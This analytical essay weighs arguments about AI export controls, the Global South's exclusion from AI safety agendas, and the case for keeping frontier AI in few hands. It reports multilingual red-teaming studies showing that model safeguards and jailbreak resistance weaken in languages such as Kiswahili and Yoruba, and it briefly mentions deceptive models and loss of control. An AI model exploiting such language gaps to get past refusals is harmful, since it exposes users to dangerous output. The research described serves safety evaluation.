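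Amodei and the critics mostly agree about what the controls might do, but disagree about whether that would be good. Others doubt that the controls would work this way, and India's experience gives them some evidence. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, compares cases from the nuclear, space, defence and computing sectors and finds that denial succeeds only when several conditions coincide, which is rare. Denial may instead push the target to become independent. He expects the American-Chinese rivalry to end in a lasting split of the technology market, which would fall short of lasting American dominance.

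Governments can also lift restrictions. Carnegie India (2024) reports that the share of American exports to India needing a licence fell from 25 per cent in 1999 to 0.1 per cent in 2008. But this happened after relations between the two countries had improved, so a state that Washington still regards as a rival has little reason to expect the same. Only large countries can realistically become self-sufficient. China can develop its own chips at great cost, but Laos would only exchange one foreign supplier for another.

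The fourth premise is also in tension with the conclusion. If an early advantage compounded strongly enough, the leaders would pull away without any restrictions, so they would explain little of the gap. If it hardly compounded, the lead would last only as long as the controls did. Restrictions make the most difference between these extremes, where a few years of protection would let the leaders build a self-sustaining advantage. Amodei's case for controls seems to assume something like this, but he presents it as a possibility, and nobody has shown that AI is in that range.

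### China: a place at the frontier

China has made this argument officially since October 2023, when its foreign ministry published the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Initiative says all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". It opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI, and disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". By mentioning social systems, China answers the claim that authoritarian states should not have the most advanced AI. The same document calls for risk-based testing and for AI that always remains under human control, so China does not reject safety rules as such.

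The *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which China published at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, is milder. It drops the phrases about exclusive groups and monopolies and instead asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also asks them to help the Global South in "truly accessing and utilizing AI", for example through joint laboratories and shared data. One clause calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", which apparently leaves each government to decide what is sensitive.

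China kept making the complaint despite the milder wording. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang warned that "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" would restrict AI to a few countries and companies, Firstpost reports. He also named the shortage of chips and computing power as an obstacle to progress.

China's president, Xi, took up the theme at the following year's conference in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He asked countries to prevent "new historical injustice in AI" and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" by placing one country's security over that of others. Jaswant Singh had asked for equal security for India in 1998. In the same passage, Xi calls for early warning systems and measures against malicious use, so he does not deny that AI is dangerous.

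The day before the speech, 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Xi promised developing countries a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries, AI centres run jointly with regional organisations, and 5,000 training places over five years, or about a thousand a year for the whole developing world. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a broader government plan that includes better access to computing power.

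These offers are for other countries. China itself mainly wants to compete at the frontier without American restrictions. It has money, engineers and large data centres but lacks the best chips. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company's problem was never money but bans on chip shipments. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* interprets the 2023 initiative partly as a way to protect China's own access to AI.

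### India: reliable supply and its own capability

Takshashila Institution's *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026) argues that India has some reason to welcome controls on China, because it does not want China to dominate every layer of AI, from chips to applications. But India gains nothing if its own access to chips depends on "the policy mood of the US administration". It designs many chips, imports most of the computing power it uses, and has a large market for AI applications. Sudden changes in American policy would hurt India even if they were aimed at another country.

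TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits* observes that online access to foreign models carries the same risk. Amit Kapoor and Sheen Zutshi draw this lesson from the June order. They compare the order with earlier denials, after which India built up its nuclear programme over decades, and conclude that being a large customer does not give a country control. They call it fair that American political decisions put foreign customers second, and do not claim that India was wronged.

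The India's World article draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. It calls for India to work more closely with foreign partners while it still can, so that it develops its own foundations without trying to make everything at home. This approach carries less risk of a wasted decade, but it depends on finding partners whom Washington cannot overrule.

*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a March 2026 essay from the Takshashila Institution, is the Indian text that deals most directly with AI safety, although it does not discuss India's exclusion. It is about a dispute between Anthropic and the American military. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to let the military use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, responded by declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label previously applied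 only to foreign adversaries.

The essay partly blames Anthropic for its own trouble. Anthropic and other laboratories had spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and asking for non-proliferation measures. If AI is that dangerous, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does, and officials agreed that AI was dangerous but not that the companies should be in charge of it. The essay calls the nuclear analogy "an attempt at regulatory capture as much as it was a safety argument". Regulatory capture means that companies shape their industry's rules to suit themselves, in this case by making it harder for competitors to enter.

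This lets critics connect safety arguments to exclusion, because a government can use the laboratories' warnings to justify controls the laboratories never asked for. The charge about motive is less convincing. The essay's main evidence for it is that the rules would benefit the laboratories, but a company can profit from a warning it sincerely believes. The exclusion the essay describes is also commercial, so a new company in California would face the same barriers as one in Bengaluru unless the rules also took nationality into account.

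### Smaller states: a share of the benefits

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke for a broader group of countries at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he said that the future of AI could not be decided by a handful of countries or left to "the whims of a few ...". He warned that without more investment, many countries would be "logged out of the AI age", but he did not mention export controls. He asked for skills, data and affordable computing power, and for a UN fund to help pay for them. Poor countries would need all of these even if the United States lifted every restriction.

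WAICO appeals to the same need. In *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, Xiong (2026) argues that getting the means to build any AI system is a more basic problem for WAICO's founding members than governing frontier systems. Xiong writes as a supporter, but a June 2026 study described by aicentral gives the argument some backing. It compared WAICO with fifteen other AI governance bodies and found that none of the eight Western or like-minded ones made development central to its work.

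By August WAICO had 38 members. The United States was then reportedly drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). This would be a hard choice for a government that wants American models and Chinese training. India had stayed out of WAICO, as Outlook Business' *China's New AI Governance Body Explained* reports.

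No single concession would satisfy all these governments. If the United States sold China its best chips, China would get most of what it asks for, but India would face a stronger rival and Cameroon still could not afford a large data centre. A firm American promise of uninterrupted access would suit India but could leave China out completely. Cheap computing time and training would help Cameroon far more than China or India. A phrase such as "the Global South's demand for AI" groups together interests that partly conflict.

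### Arguments from justice

Philosophers and lawyers have argued that such gaps are unjust as well as inconvenient. The Cairo Review sets out three arguments based on the work of different philosophers.

The first argument starts from fair trade. Aaron James argues that countries trade for mutual gain, so the rules of trade must give every participant a fair share of that gain. Strict patent and copyright rules can be fair between rich countries but unfair to poor ones, which lose more from them than they gain. The Cairo Review applies this reasoning to export controls, which may put developing countries at a further disadvantage even when China is the target. However, trade agreements have long let governments restrict exports for essential security reasons. Countries know this when they join the trading system, so the argument is strongest against controls that go further than security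 requires.

The second argument comes from Laura Valentini, who holds that a global economic system that coerces people must be justifiable to all of them, or it fails to respect them as equals. But refusing to sell something is not obviously coercion. The argument is stronger when the United States stops a third country from selling, as it did when its threat of trade penalties led Russia to withhold rocket technology from India. Chip controls work partly this way, since they also apply to foreign manufacturers.

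The third argument follows Charles Beitz, who holds that countries with closely connected economies owe one another a fair distribution of essential resources. Nobody deserves the oil that happens to lie under their country. AI is different because people built it, which seems to give the builders some claim to it. One reply is that they built it partly from other people's work. Xi makes a similar point when he says AI contains humanity's collective wisdom. This reply might justify a claim to some of the income or to access on fair terms, but a right to the model weights would need a much stronger argument.

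Effoduh and colleagues look for a legal duty. They draw on John Rawls, who held that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit its worst-off members, and on the capabilities approach, which judges a society by what its people are actually able to do. They also draw on scholars of Third World approaches to international law, who argue that international law developed alongside colonial rule and still favours the countries that benefited from colonialism. These scholars argue that a rule can apply equally to all states on paper and still preserve an old hierarchy, because the powerful states wrote it.

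Effoduh and colleagues conclude that closing the AI divide is a duty rather than charity, based on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 treaty. Article 2(1) commits its members to cooperate internationally to realise the rights it contains, and Article 15 includes the right to benefit from scientific progress. They propose four tests for any arrangement: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a say in technical standards, and whether poorer countries gain capacity of their own.

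The legal argument has a large gap because the United States, which has the most AI computing power, signed the covenant in 1977 but never ratified it, and so is not bound by its terms. Rawls also declined to apply his principle between countries, although Beitz and others have done so. Effoduh and colleagues examine six kinds of obstacle, including energy, finance and climate risk, but only geopolitics and perhaps access to compute have much to do with restrictions. Their four tests are still useful. The Diffusion Rule, for example, would have done poorly on the third, since India had no vote on its tier.

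Defenders of controls reply that national security outweighs claims of justice. The Cairo Review answers that such claims may not be something a government can weigh against its other interests, and warns that governments tend to overreach when they believe they are in a crisis. Yet it asks only that controls be limited to truly strategic technologies and checked to see whether they work, which seems to allow some weighing of justice against security.

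### The ambitions behind the charge

Many observers distrust the charge because China is making it. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, Kendra Schaefer describes the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as an opportunity to make the world depend on Chinese technology, and WAICO as a way of steering the Global South towards that technology. Johanna Costigan finds China's claim to be a developing country increasingly strained. She also doubts that Beijing would support Taiwan's effort to build a language model from its own data, although Xi's speech praises cultural diversity. Rebecca Arcesati mentions press reports that China may restrict access to its own open-weight models.

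These are good reasons to doubt that China would share a lead if it had one, or that joining WAICO would free a country from dependence. They also weaken China's complaint of injustice, because a government cannot easily object to others withholding technology for national security while withholding its own for the same reason.

But China's motives don't affect whether few countries can build advanced AI or whether a lead in it compounds. Amodei thinks a lead may compound, and he does not want to help China. His support is not fully independent evidence, though, at least for the first premise. A company that sells frontier AI benefits if people believe AI will decide everything, and so does a government that wants access to chips.

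The same suspicion applies to those who defend the restrictions. Anthropic openly says that democracies must lead in AI and that whoever leads can shape its rules and norms. This is a bid for advantage, even if a defensible one. Nearly everyone on both sides has an interest in the outcome, so discounting every argument from an interested party would exclude almost all of them.

The complaints of small states are harder to dismiss as ambition. The governments of Laos and Cameroon may well use the language of justice to attract Chinese money, but neither is likely to dominate AI. Nobody has to trust their motives to check how much electricity and computing power they have, what the restrictions prevent them from buying, and whether they have a say in the rules.

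## The case that safety research sets its agenda for rich countries

The second form of the critique concerns which harms AI safety researchers examine, which languages they test models in, and who sits on the bodies that define risk. A country could object to these choices even if it had all the chips it wanted. Anthony and colleagues made a mild version of this argument, that AI governance builds in the assumptions of richer countries. Others have since made it more forcefully, and there is now some data to test it against.

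### Model risks and deployment risks

In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people, help with a biological attack or break into computer networks. Deployment risks arise when an institution uses a system among particular people. Orembo, who works for the think tank Research ICT Africa and helps draft Kenya's AI policy, argues that the global safety agenda increasingly measures model risks and overlooks the deployment risks behind many of the harms Africans already experience.

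Her examples are ordinary: a credit-scoring system that shuts informal workers out of loans, a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot realistically refuse, an automated welfare system with no way to appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause such harm, because the tests do not cover its use in welfare offices or clinics.

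Orembo also explains why the same rule can protect people in one country and not in another. A company's transparency report helps if journalists read it, a regulator can act on it and a court will hear the case. In Australia, for example, the Robodebt scheme used automated calculations between 2015 and 2019 to claim unlawful debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients, until legal challenges and press coverage forced the government to stop and repay them. Orembo's argument implies that the same software would have done more damage in a country where people could not fight back in these ways.

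One could answer that other fields already deal with these harms. Data protection lawyers work on digital identity, and a researcher who studies biological weapons has no special duty to fix welfare appeals. Orembo doesn't ask that researcher to stop, and she calls the frontier dangers legitimate concerns. Her complaint is strongest when governments treat "AI safety" as everything they need to coordinate on, because whatever it leaves out then gets less money and testing. Her distinction is also not always clear, since a mistranslated prescription is a deployment harm but starts with a defect in the model that a test in the right language would have caught.

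### Whose safety

A more radical version of the critique objects to the idea of safety itself. This decolonial argument holds that present-day ideas and institutions carry on the hierarchies of colonial rule. Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a master's student of Māori descent, made it on a panel recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). He said that the idea of safety "has been colonized", and asked whom safety was for, from what, and where. He wanted safety to begin with present damage, such as the water and electricity that data centres consume while Pacific islands lose land to the sea.

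He is right that any definition of safety covers only some people and some dangers, and that those who write it may mistake their own worries for everyone's. But he also describes the safety movement as a kind of theology that ignores present harms to chase undefined futures. He dismisses the forecasts without showing that they are unlikely, and a danger such as an engineered pandemic would reach the Pacific too.

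Other speakers on the panel wanted a wider definition of safety. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies would include the loss of call-centre jobs and the absence of Creole languages from training data. Maia Levy Daniel said that Latin America has no clear definition of AI safety, and that Spanish has no perfect translation of the term. Bills in the region mostly deal with bias, transparency and privacy.

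*Whose Safety?* (2026) tries to test the decolonial argument by counting published papers. It derives three expectations about safety research from the work of Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who argued that European thought mistakes one kind of person for humanity as a whole. It states in advance which results would contradict them. Over six years, the share of accepted papers that dealt with AI safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent and overtook the share on AI ethics. None of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities.

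A zero in more than two thousand papers is striking, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Many safety papers name no community at all because they cover topics such as detecting deception in a model's outputs. The result also depends on how the papers are sorted, since work on racial bias tends to count as ethics, which would leave little of it in the safety category. Still, if those harms belong under ethics, it matters that safety research has overtaken ethics research.

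### Who sits on the bodies that define risk

In 2024, government institutes that test frontier models formed an international network. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only African member, and none are from Latin America or South Asia. The network writes guidance for outside evaluators, so its members help decide what counts as a good test.

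Lack of capacity explains part of this. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) found that only 26.8 per cent of the states it measured had done anything concrete about the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that no African country had a dedicated safety institute. Yet Kenya belongs to the network, so a country apparently doesn't need an institute to join. India, which announced an institute in 2025, is not a member, though it may have chosen to stay out. Orembo holds the absent governments partly responsible, because she thinks they deny themselves a chance to shape the agenda and to test foreign systems. Membership doesn't guarantee access to models either, because the institutes depend on voluntary agreements with companies. Even Britain's institute has lost access to one American model.

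The United Nations has a much broader membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members chosen with regional balance in mind and no more than two of any nationality. The panel presented a preliminary report in July 2026 at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which was open to all 193 member states. According to Orembo, the panel found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, partly because the Global South depends on foreign technology, and cited machine translations that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". So at least one body that defines risk has looked at the harms she describes.

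The dialogue was less helpful to her case. Its safety session was about making national rules compatible, which left little room to discuss what safety means. Scientists warned about models that deceive people, while most governments from the Global South talked about power and capacity. Pakistan's delegate complained that a small group of countries and companies writes the standards. Costa Rica's science minister said that if a few countries own the AI infrastructure, most of the evidence about its risks will come from those countries too.

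The international summits on AI have moved towards the critics' position since 2023. Britain hosted the first, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and devoted it to misuse and loss of control. About 30 countries signed declarations there and at the next summit in Seoul, and the Bletchley signatories included Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. More than 60 signed at the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, although Britain and the United States refused. Over 100 countries took part in the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to a UN official in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). At that summit, frontier AI companies promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of performance in more languages.

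Rich countries were also losing interest in the word "safety", so the Global South does not deserve all the credit for this change. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. That December, the network of institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, without adding any members from poorer countries. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the network's new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

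### Safeguards in other languages

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but they do much of this training and testing in English. A model may therefore refuse a request in English but grant it in Hausa. Researchers have measured this part of the critique better than any other.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that several of the network's institutes ran together on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested the models in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). People who knew each language judged whether the answers were safe and relevant. For both models, the rate of acceptable answers in other languages stayed within about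 10 to 15 per cent of the English rate. Mandarin and Japanese were among the languages that lagged, so the gap was not confined to the languages of poorer countries. Results were weakest on jailbreaking, where at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English did worse than other languages.

These results come from a single run of models released in 2024. Membership also affected which languages were tested, because the institutes picked languages their own experts knew. They tested Cantonese and Kiswahili but not Hindi, Arabic or Hausa.

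Tests that concentrate on African languages have found larger gaps. *LSR* (2026) gave models matched harmful requests in English and four West African languages. The models refused about 90 per cent of the requests in English, but between 35 and 55 per cent in the other languages. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) covered ten languages, from Amharic to isiZulu. An AI model wrote scenarios specific to each country, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected the machine translations. Another AI model then scored how well each system handled the requests, from 0 to 100. The table gives some of the safety scores.

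| Model | African languages | English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 |

The first two models are closed (users can reach them only through their providers), and their gaps are small. The other three are open-weight, and the two smallest models lose more than half their score outside English. OpenAI makes both the scoring model and GPT-5.6 Luna, so Luna's near-perfect result deserves some caution. But the overall pattern probably reflects a real difference, because the same model scored the English answers.

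Some of the apparent safety is also accidental. A model that cannot write coherent Wolof will fail to explain how to make a weapon, and a simple count of unhelpful answers could record that failure as a refusal. The model will be just as useless to someone with an innocent question. In the same test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 for language quality in African languages, against 74.1 in English.

These results are a problem for countries that want independence. A hospital in Lagos could run a small open-weight model on its own machines, without fear that a foreign government might cut it off, but the safeguards on this kind of model are weakest in Yoruba. The safest model in the table runs on its provider's machines, so the hospital could lose access to it.

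The gap looks more like neglect than a hard technical problem. Azime and colleagues trained a small filter for African languages that performed about as well as models up to 30 times larger. One small model's score for distinguishing safe and unsafe requests rose from 75.5 to 86.8 per cent after further training on their examples. These results support a claim about the effect of research priorities, but not about intent. Companies have good reason to fix the problem, since anyone in London or New York can use a translation program to put a harmful request into one of these languages.

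### The reply from safety researchers in the Global South

Some researchers from these countries reject the idea that catastrophic risk is a rich country's concern. Several of them belong to the ILINA Program, a group in Nairobi that trains African researchers in AI safety. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could influence whether a global catastrophe happens. They give four reasons:

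- Developers may train very capable models in data centres located there.
- Workers there supply much of the human feedback that companies use to train models.
- Local developers may modify powerful open-weight models and make them more dangerous.
- These governments have often shaped international rules, as they did on climate change and drug patents.

This argument is about influence and would hold even if the countries themselves were in little danger. It also gives the critics some support. Abungu, Malonza and Adan note that when Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder in the field, hired for AI policy jobs in 2023, it preferred candidates who specialised in the United States, the European Union, Britain or China. Few people will study other countries if funders assume those countries don't matter.

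In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that these countries are themselves at risk. They expect AI that matches or surpasses human abilities to do more harm in societies that are already vulnerable. They list six dangers: a harsher economy, deadlier armed conflict, more durable dictatorship, mass manipulation, the further subordination of local cultures, and loss of control over AI, which could at worst cause human extinction.

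Armed conflict illustrates the argument. Africa had more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. Rebels and weak governments cannot build advanced AI weapons, but foreign backers already supply drones to the warring sides in Sudan and could supply AI weapons too. Prices also tend to fall, so rebels and weak governments may eventually be able to buy such weapons themselves. The argument also applies to dictatorships. A ruler who relies on soldiers to put down protests cannot be sure they will obey. An AI system would be less likely to disobey, and many of these countries lack courts strong enough to stop its use.

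The argument about manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and add that adult literacy is lower in sub-Saharan Africa. But trust may reflect good experience with technology, and the idea that less schooling makes people easier for AI to manipulate is a guess based on studies of misinformation.

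Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy gave a more immediate example on the Brookings panel. Scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia already employ hundreds of thousands of people, and models that write convincing messages or clone voices would make them more effective. This kind of cybercrime is both a standard subject of frontier safety research and a current problem in Southeast Asia.

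In this reply, Abungu and colleagues, like Orembo, hold that the danger of a system depends on the institutions around it, and both point to weak courts and regulators. They differ over where a poor country should focus its limited attention. Abungu and colleagues think general concern about AI is not enough and want these countries to try to influence the most capable systems before they arrive. Orembo wants them to test the systems they already import. The choice depends partly on how soon one expects the more capable systems, and partly on whether a poor country could influence them at all. A regulator that could test an imported welfare system would have at least some of the staff needed for both tasks.

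### The Global South network

The Global South AI Safety Research Network, launched at the New Delhi summit on 20 February 2026, tries to supply the missing evidence. Its speakers called it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the engineering institute IIT Madras, and ITS Rio in Brazil. According to Digital Watch, the network announced five projects for its first year:

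- tests of how well models perform in many languages;
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in a database of incidents;
- guidelines for governments that buy AI systems;
- new methods of evaluation, including work on labour markets;
- an evaluation of AI tools that give health information to doctors.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of an error such tests might catch. When a pregnant woman in Malawi says that her waters have broken, her words translate literally into English as saying that she has thrown away water. A health chatbot that relied on this translation could miss an emergency, and testing it in English would not reveal the error.

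None of the five projects deals with biological weapons or loss of control, so the network largely accepts Orembo's view of what is missing. The task is also large. Chenai Chair said that Masakhane, which builds language data for Africa, works on 50 of the continent's more than 2,000 documented languages. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network "timely but also late" and said its researchers would need computing power and access to the models. Open models are one way to get that access, though companies still choose what to release.

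### More of the technology, or different terms

The demand for access and the critique of research often appear in the same speech, but they can conflict. Guterres wants poor countries to have more computing power, while Kereopa-Yorke sees the data centres that provide it as a new form of colonialism. Thigo, somewhere between them, wants African researchers to have computing power and African countries to build their own models, but also wants developers to answer for the harm AI does to water and the environment.

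The two complaints also call for different remedies. A country that cannot buy chips wants a restriction lifted. The harms on Orembo's list call for more rules, such as a right to appeal or a regulator able to suspend a system that fails in the local language. These rules would slow the arrival of AI, and a minister eager to modernise might see them as another barrier. Abhishek Singh of India's AI mission seemed aware of this at the launch. He said the main aim was still to spread AI, because some people take talk of safe AI as an attempt to stifle innovation.

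Governments also cause some of the harm. They run many of the identity and welfare systems that worry Orembo, and Abungu and colleagues cite reports of AI surveillance of journalists and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Biswas's objection to India's talk of nuclear apartheid applies here too, because people who demand access for a country treat it as a single claimant. Access to better chips might satisfy the Ugandan government's complaint but leave the country's journalists worse off.

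## The case for keeping the most dangerous AI in few hands

Those who favor keeping the most dangerous AI in few hands argue that wide access would leave everyone worse off, including people in the countries that now lack it. They rely mainly on four arguments, which do not all support the same policy.

### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck.

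Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons need fissile material, which is difficult and expensive to produce. Almost nobody wants to destroy a city, but a few people would do it out of hatred or delusion, or for extortion. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so and that no threat of punishment would stop them. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000.

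Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which police cannot reliably stop individuals before they act, states cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

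Limiting how many people have a dangerous technology lowers the chance that any of them will use it for destruction. If one person in a million would do so, the chance that a group of 1,000 includes at least one such person is about 0.1 per cent. For a group of a million, it is 63 per cent. Changing people's motives would help much less. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because even a few may be enough. For biology, he suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting everyone buy a synthesis machine. An AI company that offers a model online but keeps the weights has a similar arrangement.

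However, easy mass destruction is only one of the four kinds of vulnerability Bostrom describes. In another, a few powerful states have the means to devastate civilisation and a reason to do it, for instance because whoever strikes first wins. Keeping the technology from everyone except two superpowers would not remove that danger. Restricting access also fails if the ingredients are already as common as glass and batteries. Accepting Bostrom's whole argument means accepting far more than export controls. His general solution is much stronger policing and global governance, and he imagines everyone wearing a device that films them constantly.

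The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do increasing damage with guns, germs or computer hacking, and he warns against basing policy on extreme and unlikely cases. The lack of data is a good reason for doubt, though a black ball would by definition break with the past. Nobody has shown that any current AI model is a black ball. If a future model were one, any restriction would have to come before its developer released the weights.

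### The unilateralist's curse

Having many holders can also be dangerous even when all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone, and who can each take a step that would affect all the others. If each acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is optimal, because it only takes the most optimistic person to decide in favour. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder may have overpaid, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

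Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone. Suppose that publishing a certain model's weights would do more harm than good, and that each developer able to publish them has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one publishes is then 14 per cent with three developers and 79 per cent with thirty.

This argument is a weaker case for keeping AI in few hands than it seems, because the risk comes from people acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage anyone from going ahead without the others. If the three developers decided by majority vote, the chance of a wrong release would fall to 0.7 per cent. With thirty voters it would be practically zero, as long as they made their mistakes independently. A large international body that decided jointly could be safer than three companies that did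 not consult one another.

The curse can also work in reverse. If any one of several suppliers can block a useful transfer of technology, the most fearful supplier decides, and too few transfers take place. The Missile Technology Control Regime gives each member a similar veto over admitting new members, which let Italy hold up India's admission.

An online essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that history does not support the principle of conformity, and quotes a similar concession from the 2016 paper. People who publish unpopular findings or expose official wrongdoing usually act without general consent, and others often thank them later. But the historical record cannot include a unilateral act that ended civilisation, so it is a poor guide to the worst cases.

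### A race between teams

The third argument is that rivals in a race take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

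Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose all the teams have the same safety level and one of them lowers its own by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss:

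*s* = μ/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Each extra team lowers *s*, because a team that will probably lose anyway risks little by being careless. The model has another formula for teams that know only their own capability, and a third for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster from all three formulas, with *e* arbitrarily set to 1 and μ to 2.

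| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding three teams makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table. But adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others. If *e* is 0.5 and μ is 6, the chance of disaster falls from an already small 2.1 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

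In the model, reducing the number of teams by shutting some out can also increase the danger if it causes enough hostility. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the danger depends on *e* multiplied by *n*. Suppose that μ is 2 and a policy cuts the number of teams from five to three, but the resulting hostility doubles *e* from 0.5 to 1. The chance of disaster then rises from 20 to 33 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, share discoveries and build trust between nations, which would reduce rivalry without excluding anyone.

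All of this depends on the strong assumptions that the first powerful AI decides everything, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that nobody can make a team take precautions. No one knows the real values of μ or *e*, so the model can show how a race might become dangerous but not how dangerous the present one is.

### Fewer holders to inspect

Concentration may also make supervision easier. A small number of skilled inspectors can watch three companies more closely than thirty, and a government can find a few huge data centres more easily than many small ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, so that they could check how it trains models as well as the finished product. He compares these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and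 says Anthropic will accept them whether or not other companies do.

Inspectors need this kind of access because they can see little from outside. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests left out underground explosions, which other countries could not detect from a distance. Later agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Verification therefore depends more on whether companies admit inspectors than on whether there are three companies or thirty.

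An inspector who checked companies' precautions, and could stop a company that neglected them, would remove much of the advantage of cutting corners. The racing model doesn't count against this kind of inspection, because the information that makes its race more dangerous is about capability.

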